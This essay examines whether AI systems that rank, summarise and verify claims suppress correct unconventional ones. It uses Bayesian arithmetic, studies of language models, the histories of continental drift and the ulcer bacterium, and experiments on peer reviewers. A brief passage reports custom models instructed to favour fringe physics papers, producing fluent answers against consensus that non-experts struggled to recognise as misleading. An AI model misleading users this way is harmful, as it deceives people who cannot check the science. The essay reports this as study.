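# Whether AI systems that filter information suppress correct but unconventional claims

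## What the worry is, and how suppression differs from justified doubt

Most people learn of scientific and public claims through gatekeepers, meaning any people, institutions or AI systems whose rankings, summaries or verdicts decide which claims others see or take seriously. Journal editors, referees and newspapers have long done this work. Language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks, now do a good deal of it too, by reviewing papers, answering research questions, ranking sources and checking facts. The question is whether they give correct claims that contradict prevailing opinion less credence than the evidence warrants.

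An AI system can do three things to a claim: rank it, summarise the literature around it, or verify it. Few readers will see a claim ranked on the tenth page of search results. A summary may shrink a minority view to half a sentence or omit it. Verification returns a verdict, such as "false" on a news item or "reject" on a paper. *We need to rein in AI's gatekeeping of science* states the worry most plainly. It argues that chatbots have become the main gateway to scientific information, and that their recommendations favour highly cited papers and push innovative work to the margins.

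A claim may deserve a low ranking. An unconventional claim is one that contradicts, or differs greatly from, what most specialists in a field currently believe, and most such claims are wrong. Suppression means giving a claim less credence or visibility than its evidence and a fair prior warrant, whether or not anyone intends it. A wrongful rejection occurs when a filter rejects a correct claim, and a wrongful acceptance occurs when it lets an incorrect one through.

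### How a language model comes to favour common opinion

Much of a language model's preference for orthodox claims can come from how often those claims appear in its training text, without anyone programming it in. The model learns by predicting the next word across a huge body of text, so a statement that occurs often influences it more than one that occurs once. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model's measured rate of belief was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100, and 0.32 with 500. A new unconventional claim usually appears in one paper, while the view it contradicts appears in hundreds of textbooks, reviews and web pages.

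Training can also favor true statements over false ones that are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) assigned the right answer 59% of the probability, whereas copying frequencies would have produced 50%. When a single false rule generated all the errors, the right answer's share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. The models did favor the right answer over one false rule of a different construction. These were tiny models doing algebra, but the result bears on the worry because a mistaken field usually repeats the same error in book after book, and training did not reliably remove consistent errors.

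Human raters add a second pull. After the first stage of training, developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the reward a rater gives an answer like this:

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model) + noise

The base model is the model before this adjustment, and the probability it gives a text serves as a measure of how typical the text is. The estimate of α is based on 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness, taken from a public set of ratings that scores correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Raters still favoured the more typical answer, and the estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality.

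Training then amplifies this tilt. Among equally useful answers, it raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β, where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the base model. Suppose the base model gives two such answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, and α equals β. Then γ is 2, so the ratio between them rises from 4:1 to 16:1, and the probabilities become 94% and 6%. The familiar answer wins this way only when raters see no difference in merit, which may well happen when a non-specialist rates a claim at the edge of a field.

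A model's preference for typical text when it writes may not carry over to its judging. The one direct test of this, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), found very little effect. It followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through their stages of training, both as writers and as judges of short stories. Their writing became clearly more predictable. But when they chose the better of two stories, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point at the best estimate, though the data could not exclude a shift of about 5 points for the most unequal pairs. Short fiction is very different from peer review, but what a model writes is still poor evidence of how it judges.

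Ranking systems also depend on raters. Google says more than 10,000 people evaluate search results using the same written guidelines, and their ratings help it decide whether a change to the search engine is an improvement. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions*, the guidelines now include examples for AI Overviews, Google's machine-written summaries.

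Instructions can also change which claims a model favours. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting, equally plausible facts about fictional people and places, and varied only the named source. As a group, the models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Telling Qwen models to assess the credibility of sources and disregard mere repetition strengthened this preference. Instructions can equally make a model favour fringe claims. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) instructed custom models to prioritise selected fringe papers on gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant. The models gave fluent answers that contradicted the scientific consensus, and non-experts had trouble recognising them as misleading.

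These pulls could compound if filtered output becomes the next model's training text. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes simulations in which a verifier repeatedly selects the samples nearest to its own reference. When each selection replaced the earlier data, the smallest component of a mixed dataset vanished in runs with 100 and 300 samples. Keeping the old data slowed the loss but did not stop it. The samples were drawn from statistical distributions, so applying the result to scientific opinions is an analogy.

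### Bayes' rule, and counting the experts twice

None of this is suppression yet. Common opinion in a mature science is usually right, so a system that leans towards it will usually be right too. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* observes that even Grok, the xAI model whose developers have tried to bend its output to their ideology, gives accurate answers on climate change, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified crops with surprising consistency. Telling whether a system leans too far towards common opinion requires some arithmetic.

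Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a degree of belief. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before new evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose one in fifty claims of a certain kind is correct. This base rate makes the prior odds 1 to 49. Now an experiment gives a result that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by 100 gives posterior odds of 100 to 49, so the probability that the claim is true rises from 2% to about 67%.

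Next suppose that a reviewer, human or machine, notices that most specialists reject the claim, and treats their rejection as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 10. The odds fall to 10 to 49, or about 17%. But the prior was so low because specialists reject the claim, so the reviewer has counted their rejection twice and lowered the claim's probability by 50 percentage points without any new evidence. This double counting suppresses the claim, which a low prior alone would not do.

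Expert opinion can be fresh evidence when it responds to the new result rather than repeating the view experts held before it. If specialists have looked at the new experiment and found a contaminated sample, their objection should count, and it may be enough to reject the claim. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophical paper on AI as a carrier of knowledge, points out that dissenting experts sometimes go along with a consensus for practical purposes while keeping their objections. A headcount then overstates how much evidence supports the consensus. It also does so when experts share the same sources and therefore make the same mistakes, a problem of correlated errors that panels of AI reviewers have too.

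In one experiment, language models did something close to double counting. Schuster and colleagues gave them a table of facts from a government source and a conflicting table from a social media user, then showed the user's table twice. Every model switched to the repeated version. The average shift was about 30 points, nearly as large as the 34 points when two different users each supplied the table. When the researchers attributed a single copy to two users, which added a second source without repeating the text, the shift was only about 6 points. The models responded to the repetition and largely ignored the corroboration. The repetition helped the less trusted source here, so the effect is not a bias towards authority as such, but in most bodies of text the conventional view is repeated more often.

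If the evidence for the same long shot is only 5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises from 2% to about 9%, and a system is justified in remaining doubtful. Working scientists go further and leave some papers unread. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne draw on interviews in which physicists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) addresses the opposite worry about AI systems, that a model will retreat from well-established science as soon as a user signals doubt.

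### A thousand unconventional claims

A filter handles many claims at once, which makes the trade-off between the two errors visible. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unconventional claims are correct, the same one in fifty. The figures below are illustrative, and no one has measured these rates for a real system.

| Filter | Correct claims passed (of 20) | Wrong claims passed (of 980) | Share of all verdicts that are right |
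|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: passes 60% of correct and 5% of wrong claims | 12 | 49 | 94.3% |
| Strict: passes 30% of correct and 1% of wrong claims | 6 | about 10 | 97.6% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 98% |

Accuracy rises down the table as the filters reject more of the correct claims. The strict filter also looks better to anyone who reads only what it passes, since about 38% of that is correct, against 20% for the lenient one. It may even be the better choice. Moving from lenient to strict avoids 39 wrongful acceptances but adds 6 wrongful rejections, which is worthwhile unless missing a correct claim is more than about six and a half times as bad as passing a wrong one. It could easily be that bad for a theory like the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers, but it probably is not for a minor result. Either way, overall accuracy cannot show whether correct unconventional claims are being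 rejected, and a developer who tunes a filter for accuracy alone will move towards the strict filter in the bottom row.

### What would count as evidence

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem in checking a filter's rejections. To know that a rejected claim was misinformation, a reviewer has to know that the selection process was reliable, but to know that the process was reliable, the reviewer has to know that the claims it rejected were misinformation. Expert consensus does not obviously solve this problem, especially when the complaint is that the filter follows consensus too closely.

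One way to test for suppression is to give the same system claims that are known in advance to have equal support but differ in how conventional they are, and compare the scores. A gap would not prove suppression, because the less conventional claim may deserve a lower prior. In the worked example, counting the experts twice gives the same 17% as starting from prior odds of 1 to 490 and counting them once. A good test therefore has to measure the system's prior and its response to evidence separately, not just its final verdict.

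In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a biology hypothesis before any evidence and again after each of up to 16 experimental results. Half of the hypotheses were true. Given a random true hypothesis and a random false one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the true one higher about three times in four, yet their stated probabilities scored no better than a constant guess of 50%. The probabilities were too low overall, perhaps only because the models had a sceptical prior and the test included unusually many true hypotheses. But every model changed its estimates by more than the outcomes justified, so these systems do not generally underweight evidence. The test cannot show whether surprising hypotheses fared worse, because the hypotheses were not sorted by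 how conventional they were.

In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) varied whether expected biology favored the second-best answer to a puzzle. Their puzzles concern twelve fictional laboratories, some of which have accidentally reversed every sign in their records, so that increases read as decreases. Pairs of laboratories ran the same experiments, and whether their reports agree is a clue to whose records are reversed. Each puzzle has 24 constraints. One answer satisfies 23 of them, a rival satisfies 22, and no other satisfies more than 21. In one version, the rival fits expected biology better. In the other, the experimenters reversed both reports in selected pairs, which removes that advantage without changing any constraint.

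Claude Opus 5 found the best-supported answer in 96% of cases when the constraints were stated as bare logic. When they were written as scientific prose and the biology suggested a rival answer, it found the best-supported answer in 27% of cases and chose the rival in 71%. When the biology no longer suggested the rival, those figures were 79% and 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol found the best-supported answer in 65% of cases when the biology suggested the rival and 77% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

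This is the closest thing so far to a direct demonstration of suppression, though the verdict on Claude is arguable. Under the rival answer, 15 to 21 more of the laboratory reports agree with expected biology, which someone who knows the biology has a real reason to weigh. But the prompt allowed for only one inconsistent relation, and the rival answer leaves two constraints unmet. Zeevi and colleagues decline to say that keeping to the constraints is the more scientific choice, and the "expected" directions were suggested by a language model and not independently validated. Another of their comparisons suggests where the trouble may lie. When the expected biology still favored the rival answer and the prompt asked for the problem to be put in formal terms, Claude Opus 5 was right in 44% of cases. Adding one sentence, which said that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment,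 raised that to 92%.

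## Continental drift and stomach ulcers: two correct theories that experts rejected

Experts judged unconventional claims long before AI systems did, and later evidence has settled some of those disputes. People who worry about gatekeepers often cite two of them. Most geologists rejected continental drift for about fifty years, and by the middle of the twentieth century doctors had abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Both claims were correct, but it is harder to say whether experts gave them less credence than the evidence at the time warranted. The popular versions of both stories also get important things wrong.

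### Wegener's moving continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, presented his theory to a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt on 6 January 1912 and published a book on it in 1915. He proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had since moved apart. Parts of this were old. Oreskes's *Continental Drift* recounts that mapmakers had noticed the jigsaw fit of the continental edges since the seventeenth century. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess had already explained matching fossils and rocks on distant continents by the break-up of a supercontinent. An American geologist, Frank Taylor, published a similar theory in 1910, but most of Taylor's colleagues ignored it, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*.

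Wegener was harder to ignore because he brought together evidence from several fields. Fossils of Mesosaurus, a small reptile that could hardly have crossed an ocean, turn up in both Brazil and southern Africa. Rock formations end at one coast and continue across the ocean. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets left marks in South America, Africa, India and Australia, and these marks form one compact region if the continents are moved back together.

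Many geologists thought instead that mountains were wrinkles that had formed as the Earth cooled and shrank. They explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk into the ocean. Wegener pointed out that continents consist of lighter rock floating on denser rock, as geophysicists already agreed, so a land bridge the size of a continent could not have sunk.

Wegener's own theory had a worse problem, because he could not explain what moved the continents. He suggested two forces. The first was the "pole-flight force", which comes from the Earth's rotation and pushes continents towards the equator. The Earth's bulging shape cancels nearly all of it, leaving a force roughly a millionth of a continent's weight. The second was the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon. Harold Jeffreys, a leading British geophysicist, calculated that tides strong enough to push continents through the ocean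 floor would also stop the Earth's rotation within a year. Critics also pointed out that a sea floor soft enough for a continent to plough through could not have been hard enough to crumple the continent's front edge into mountains, which is how Wegener explained the Andes.

Wegener also greatly overestimated how fast continents move. smarterGerman's *What Was Alfred Wegener's Continental Drift Theory?* quotes a March 1923 New York Times report that Greenland had moved 1,300 metres west in 37 years, or about 35 metres a year. The North Atlantic widens by about two centimetres a year, so the figure was more than a thousand times too high because of errors in measuring longitude.

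The evidence that changed minds came from magnetism and the sea floor. Rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form, and during the 1950s researchers used this to work out where the poles had been, as seen from each continent. The calculated positions agreed only if the continents had moved. In December 1959 Harry Hess, a Princeton geologist who had used his ship's sonar to chart the Pacific floor during the Second World War, heard the Australian geologist S. W. Carey lecture on such evidence. A student who was there told Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong — Almost* (2015) that Hess got up and paced the aisle for an hour and a half, chain-smoking. A few weeks later Hess began circulating a paper, which he published in 1962. It proposed that new sea floor wells up at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it,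 so they did not need to plough through anything.

Seafloor spreading could be tested from a ship. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so a spreading floor should carry stripes of alternating magnetism, mirrored on either side of a ridge. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published this idea in *Nature* in 1963. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had sent the same idea to *Nature* and then to the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, and both turned it down. A referee for the second journal thought it better suited to cocktail parties. By 1966 surveys had found the mirrored stripes. They were far more likely on a spreading floor than on a fixed one, which in Bayes' rule means an enormous likelihood ratio. Most geologists changed their minds within a few years.

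### Was the rejection reasonable?

Geologists were right to reject Wegener's mechanism. As Scientific American points out, whole plates of crust move rather than single continents, and the driving force comes from inside the planet. A careful referee in the 1920s would have rejected the forces and speeds Wegener proposed, but would still have had to decide how to interpret the fossil and glacial evidence.

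Many experts did not keep these two judgements apart. Jeffreys said that drift "explains nothing we wish to explain", which was unfair, because it explained the fossils and the ice better than sinking land bridges did. A missing mechanism justifies a lower prior, but it cannot rule out an event for which there is other evidence. Decades before anyone had a good explanation for it, geologists had accepted that ice once covered northern Europe. In the late 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes also proposed a better mechanism for drift, in which heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust. His idea was close to the modern one, though nobody at the time could test it.

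*The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) describes American earth scientists as united against drift, even calling it "unscientific", while their European colleagues were more receptive. This difference is the best evidence that something besides the facts influenced how scientists received the theory. Oreskes attributes it to American ideas of good method, which favoured patient collecting of facts over bold theories argued like a legal brief, and to assumptions about the crust that American geologists had built into their daily work. She does not think the lack of a mechanism for drift explains the difference.

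A more charitable explanation is that few North American geologists did research in the Southern Hemisphere, where the strongest evidence was. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* says that drift answered questions Americans were not asking. Geologists in South Africa, who could examine that evidence directly, were among the theory's main supporters. Someone who has examined the rocks can reasonably be more confident than someone who has read a summary of them. But the summaries were in print, and Americans who gave them no weight were making a mistake.

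Historians also disagree about the strength of the case against drift. In the usual account, a 1926 symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists in New York played a large role in drift's rejection. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, argues that Americans had debated drift extensively before then, that the symposium did not turn them against it, and that its hostile papers did not justify rejecting every theory of moving continents. Pellegrini (2019) quotes scholars who stress that geologists could not test the idea rigorously with the techniques they had. Both points can be right, because an idea that nobody can yet test should be left open. Strong doubt about drift was fair before the magnetic results of the 1950s, but calling the theory unscientific was unfair, and that part of the American reaction meets the definition of suppression.

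It is doubtful that geologists rejected Wegener partly because he was a meteorologist working outside his field. Inside Science repeats this common view, but *Plate tectonics*, a history of the subject, finds it unconvincing, pointing to his high standing in meteorology and geophysics and to the full-page obituary that *Nature* gave him after his death in Greenland in 1930. Reviewers were rude, and one, Philip Lake, called him "quite devoid of critical faculty", but harsh language was common on both sides. Specialists had access to the theory and argued about it in print for years, but students had less chance to hear of it. The Inside Science writer took introductory geology in Georgia in the late 1950s and never heard Wegener's name.

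### The bacterium in the stomach

The bacterial theory of ulcers is older than Wegener's theory. Böttcher and Letulle argued in the late nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers, and several later researchers saw spiral organisms in stomachs. In 1940 two American doctors, Freedberg and Barron, used a silver stain and found such bacteria in more than a third of stomach specimens from surgical patients. The rival theory was that excess acid caused ulcers. It was persuasive because lowering the acid relieved the pain and let ulcers heal, and because few doctors believed that bacteria could live in a place so acidic.

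In 1954 Eddy Palmer, an American gastroenterologist, published what looked like a decisive test. He found no spiral bacteria in biopsies from 1,180 patients and concluded that the earlier sightings were contamination, perhaps by organisms from the mouth that had multiplied after death or surgery. But he had used a standard stain that shows these bacteria poorly. If the 1940 figure was even roughly right, several hundred of his patients carried them. His result of zero therefore meant either that all the earlier sightings were mistaken or that his method missed every case. Readers who trusted the result because the sample was large overlooked that a large sample can't make up for a method that is unlikely to detect the bacteria.

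In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed curved bacteria in a biopsy from an inflamed stomach. He kept finding them, and in 1981 a young doctor, Barry Marshall, began studying them with him. For months they failed to grow the bacteria because the laboratory threw out its culture plates after two days. Then some plates stayed in the incubator over the Easter holiday of 1982, and colonies of the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, appeared. In a study of 100 patients, published in *The Lancet* in 1984, Warren and Marshall found bacteria in 58, including all 13 who had duodenal ulcers, which form just below the stomach.

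This correlation left open the possibility that the bacteria had settled in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall partly answered this objection in 1984 by drinking a culture of the bacteria. His stomach became inflamed within days, which showed that the organism could inflame a healthy stomach, but he did not develop an ulcer. Most infected people never do. Doctors needed to know whether killing the bacteria cured ulcers, and only trials could settle that. In one of the clearest, published in 1993 by the Austrian doctor Enno Hentschel and colleagues, duodenal ulcers came back within a year in 8% of patients who had received antibiotics and in 86% of those who had received a placebo. A panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

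The popular story, in which the profession mocked the two men until Marshall's drink shamed it into agreeing, exaggerates the resistance they met. In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia did turn down Marshall's abstract for its meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 it received. But *The Lancet* printed letters from both men that same year, specialists in bacteria welcomed the work at once, and other laboratories soon confirmed it. Kimball Atwood, an American doctor, argued in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004) that the profession accepted the theory about as fast as the evidence for it accumulated. The dates support Atwood's argument. Ten years from the first full paper to an official recommendation is not slow when each trial has to follow its patients for a year or more. If doctors suppressed the theory, they did so earlier, in the decades when hardly anyone looked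 for bacteria.

Palmer also seems to have contributed less to that neglect than the usual account suggests. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the medical literature on the causes of ulcers from the ten years before his paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory. His result seems to have confirmed what doctors already believed.

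### Zollman's model of shared bad luck

The older account of Palmer's influence inspired a mathematical model of how a community of researchers can lose a correct idea without anyone reasoning badly. Kevin Zollman, an American philosopher, presented it in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In the model, a group of doctors chooses between two treatments whose success rates they do not know. In each round, every doctor uses the treatment he or she believes is better and shares the results with neighbours in a network. The doctors then use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs from their own results and their neighbours'. They report all their results honestly, and none defers to another.

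Suppose four doctors are choosing between two treatments. Treatment A is familiar and works half the time. Treatment B is new and works 60% of the time, but nobody knows this. The model treats each doctor's beliefs as if they were a record of past cases. All four doctors start with 5 successes in 10 for A. For B, doctors 1 and 3 start with 3 successes in 5 (60%), while doctors 2 and 4 start with 4 in 10 (40%). So doctors 1 and 3 try B on ten patients each, and the other two use A.

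Doctor 1 is unlucky and gets only 2 successes. Doctor 3 gets 6, the average result for B, and each doctor using A gets 5. The doctors' new estimates of B depend on whose results they hear. In the ring, each doctor hears only from the two next to them, so doctors 1 and 3 do not hear from each other.

| Doctor | Estimate of B at the start | After round 1, everyone connected | After round 1, ring |
|---|---|---|---|
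| 1 | 60% | 44% | 33% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 44% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Everyone's estimate of A is still 50%. In the fully connected group, all four doctors now prefer A, so nobody tries B again and there are no new results on B to correct the mistake. Only a long run of bad luck with A could make them return to B. In the ring, doctor 3 has not heard about doctor 1's failures and continues with B. If B keeps giving average results, doctors 2 and 4 switch to it after the fifth round and doctor 1 after the seventh.

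With these starting beliefs and average results for A, the fully connected group drops B after one round if B succeeds in nine or fewer of its twenty patients, which happens about 13% of the time. The ring drops B after one round only if doctors 1 and 3 are both unlucky on their own, which happens about 3% of the time.

Zollman's simulations showed the same pattern. Sparser networks took longer to agree but settled on the better treatment more often, because their members kept trying different treatments for longer. Stubbornness can have the same effect, since doctors with strong initial opinions do not give up a treatment after one bad round. Combining stubbornness with a sparse network is risky, because stubborn doctors who seldom hear from each other may take a very long time to agree.

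*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) argues in reply that sparse networks help only in a narrow range of conditions. In the original simulations, the two success rates differed by a tenth of a percentage point. When Rosenstock and colleagues made the difference larger, gave each scientist more data per round, or enlarged the group, the advantage shrank until it nearly vanished, and the fully connected group was faster. Sparse networks help when the problem is hard for the number of people working on it. The four-doctor example above falls within that range because it has so few doctors and patients. If Radomski and colleagues are right about the dates, ulcers are not an example of the effect, and they doubt that the history of science has many examples.

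An AI assistant that every researcher consults connects them all. If it tells doctor 3 about doctor 1's failures with B, doctor 3 may abandon B, which survived in the ring because doctor 3 did not know about those failures. For most questions, the group learns faster and loses nothing. The danger is in fields with few research groups, noisy experiments and slight differences between the options, and disputed claims at the edge of a field often arise in such conditions. The doctors in Zollman's model share only raw results and draw their own conclusions, whereas an assistant usually passes on a conclusion as well. If it advises all four doctors to use A, even a doctor whose own patients did well on B may give it up.

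### The outsiders nobody remembers

Wegener and Marshall are famous because they turned out to be right, so their cases are weak evidence of how often rejected claims are right. In 1913, a year after Wegener's lecture, the Austrian engineer Hanns Hörbiger published a theory that ice was the basic material of the cosmos. Like Wegener, he was an outsider with a sweeping theory that specialists dismissed. He gathered a large popular following, but his theory was wrong and few people now know his name.

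Selective memory can make unconventional claims seem far more likely to be correct than they are. If 20 of a thousand such claims are correct, as in the earlier example, and people remember half of the correct ones and one in a hundred of the wrong ones, they remember about 10 of each. Unconventional claims then seem to be correct half the time. People also forget some outsiders who were right. Taylor published on continental drift before Wegener did. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, and a disciplinary committee fined him for it.

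Being right once also doesn't guarantee being right again. Carey, whose lecture set Hess pacing, was right that the continents had moved, but he came to believe that the cause was an expanding Earth. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* notes that in 1974 A. A. and H. A. Meyerhoff were still publishing criticisms of plate tectonics and citing Jeffreys in support. By then their view was the unconventional one, and geologists were right to reject it.

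A fair test of a gatekeeper would therefore include all the disputed claims of a given period, whether or not they proved correct, and the gatekeeper would have to judge them without knowing the outcomes. No living geologist could take this test on continental drift, because they all know the theory was accepted.

### Models that have read only old text

In a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposed training language models only on text from before a chosen date. One use he suggested was measuring how surprising a later idea, such as special relativity, is to such a model. Several of these models now exist. Talkie, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick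 and colleagues, 2026), is about half Talkie's size and was trained on 54 billion tokens, with a knowledge cutoff of 1913. The Ranke-4B models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026).

Nobody appears to have used historical language models to test contested theories. Researchers have mostly measured whether the cutoff works. They give a model a short description of an event and calculate its "surprisingness" in bits per byte. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the text, divided by the text's length in bytes. On nearly 5,000 event descriptions from The New York Times, Talkie's surprisingness rises for events after 1930, most steeply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoff in the historical models they plotted, while a modern model's curve stayed flat.

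Surprise is a poor measure of disbelief, though, because it also depends on wording. A false claim in familiar wording can be less surprising than a true one in new wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

These models may also be too weak to weigh a scientific dispute. On the harder part of a grade-school science test, where most questions offer four answers and guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, Talkie 35.6% and Qwen3-4B 51.6%. They also do poorly on questions about their own period. When Luo and colleagues described events from before each model's cutoff and asked for the year and some further detail, the chat version of Talkie answered 34.5% correctly and the better version of TypewriterLM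 6.2%. Modern commercial models reason much better, but their training text includes how the old disputes ended. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, shows the same trade-off. Talkie did best among open models when the test compared the probabilities each model gave to period answers and to false or anachronistic ones, but commercial models were clearly ahead when models had to write their own answers.

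Later knowledge also leaks into these models. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. They also used modern Claude models to train its conversational version, which could bring in modern attitudes. Luo and colleagues traced a leaked answer from TypewriterLM about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a library catalogue that dates every volume of a periodical by the periodical's first year, so much later volumes passed the filter. Leaks were rare in their tests, at under 1% of later events even on the looser scoring. But this fault would be serious for continental drift, because the later evidence appeared in long-running scientific journals.

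A model with a cutoff of 1930 may not answer as if it were 1930. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian who writes *Res Obscura* reports asking Talkie 100 times what year it was. The median answer was about 1860, half a century before Wegener's lecture.

Two experiments come closer to the case of a contested theory. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on general text with references to the Earth's motion filtered out, then trained a copy further on astronomy from before Copernicus. Both models were asked to continue sentences about the heavens and other subjects. In 4.2% of its answers, the first model stated outright that the Earth moves, and the copy did so in 3.3%. About 94% of all the answers were only partly coherent, so these statements look more like accidents of wording than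 discoveries. The second experiment used GPT-1900, a model trained on text published before 1900. Its developer then trained it to explain experiments that its physics could not account for, such as the photoelectric effect. One version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. But the developer chose experiments that had overturned the old physics, so a model that called every orthodox theory wrong might do well on them.

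Talkie could support a better test of Wegener's case, because its cutoff falls after the 1926 symposium and before the sea-floor surveys. A researcher could ask it how probable drift is, describe the magnetic stripes in 1920s language, and ask again. Repeating the test with Hörbiger's ice theory and equally strong invented findings would show whether the model responds to the evidence or changes its answer whenever it is challenged. Testing the ulcer theory would require a model with a cutoff around 1980. StoriesLM, a family of small models trained on newspapers, has cutoffs only up to 1963, and the yearly ChronoGPT models begin in 1999.

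## Experiments on how human reviewers treat novel work

Nobody has yet tested a historical language model on a contested theory, but psychologists have run similar tests on human reviewers since the 1970s. An experimenter can write a paper, choose its results and see how reviewers judge it. The findings matter for AI because people compare AI reviewers with human ones, and language models learn from text that human reviewers wrote or selected.

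### The same experiment with opposite results

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent an invented manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted the use of rewards to change behaviour. The manuscript addressed a dispute of the time over whether children rewarded for a task lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists denied that they do. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods, in which preschool children earned toys for solving puzzles. One group read that the rewarded children did better after the rewards ended. For a second group, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves of the graph, so the rewarded children did worse. A third group saw no results, and two more groups saw ambiguous ones.

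Sixty-seven referees replied. These are their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6:

| What referees rated | Results supported their view | Results opposed their view | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

In Mahoney's experiment, referees scored identical methods much lower when the results were unwelcome. Part of that gap is defensible, because a very surprising result is some evidence that the experiment went wrong. The referees' response to a typing error is harder to defend. Mahoney had overlooked a mistake in the manuscript, which described eight children divided into groups of three. Only 3 of the 12 referees who read welcome results noticed it, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unwelcome ones.

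It is reasonable to check a surprising claim harder than a familiar one, but a referee who relaxes whenever the results are agreeable will accept flawed papers as well as reject sound ones. These referees disliked results that contradicted their views, giving them an average recommendation of 1.4, but they rated ambiguous results even lower, at 0.5, whichever side the paper's discussion took. The groups of referees were small and came from a single school of psychology.

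EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a larger experiment by Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues, which found a similar pattern. In it, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed a report of a clinical trial. One version reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often, gave its identical methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. A finding of no difference does not contradict orthodoxy, so the reviewers were favouring positive results rather than orthodox ones. Discover's *do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports that a later study confirmed this preference but found it was not huge.

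*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with ethics boards, which decide whether research on people may go ahead. The boards were more likely to reject proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. They gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them consistently. Because this inconsistency shows only when decisions are compared, an author who receives one such rejection cannot tell whether it was fair.

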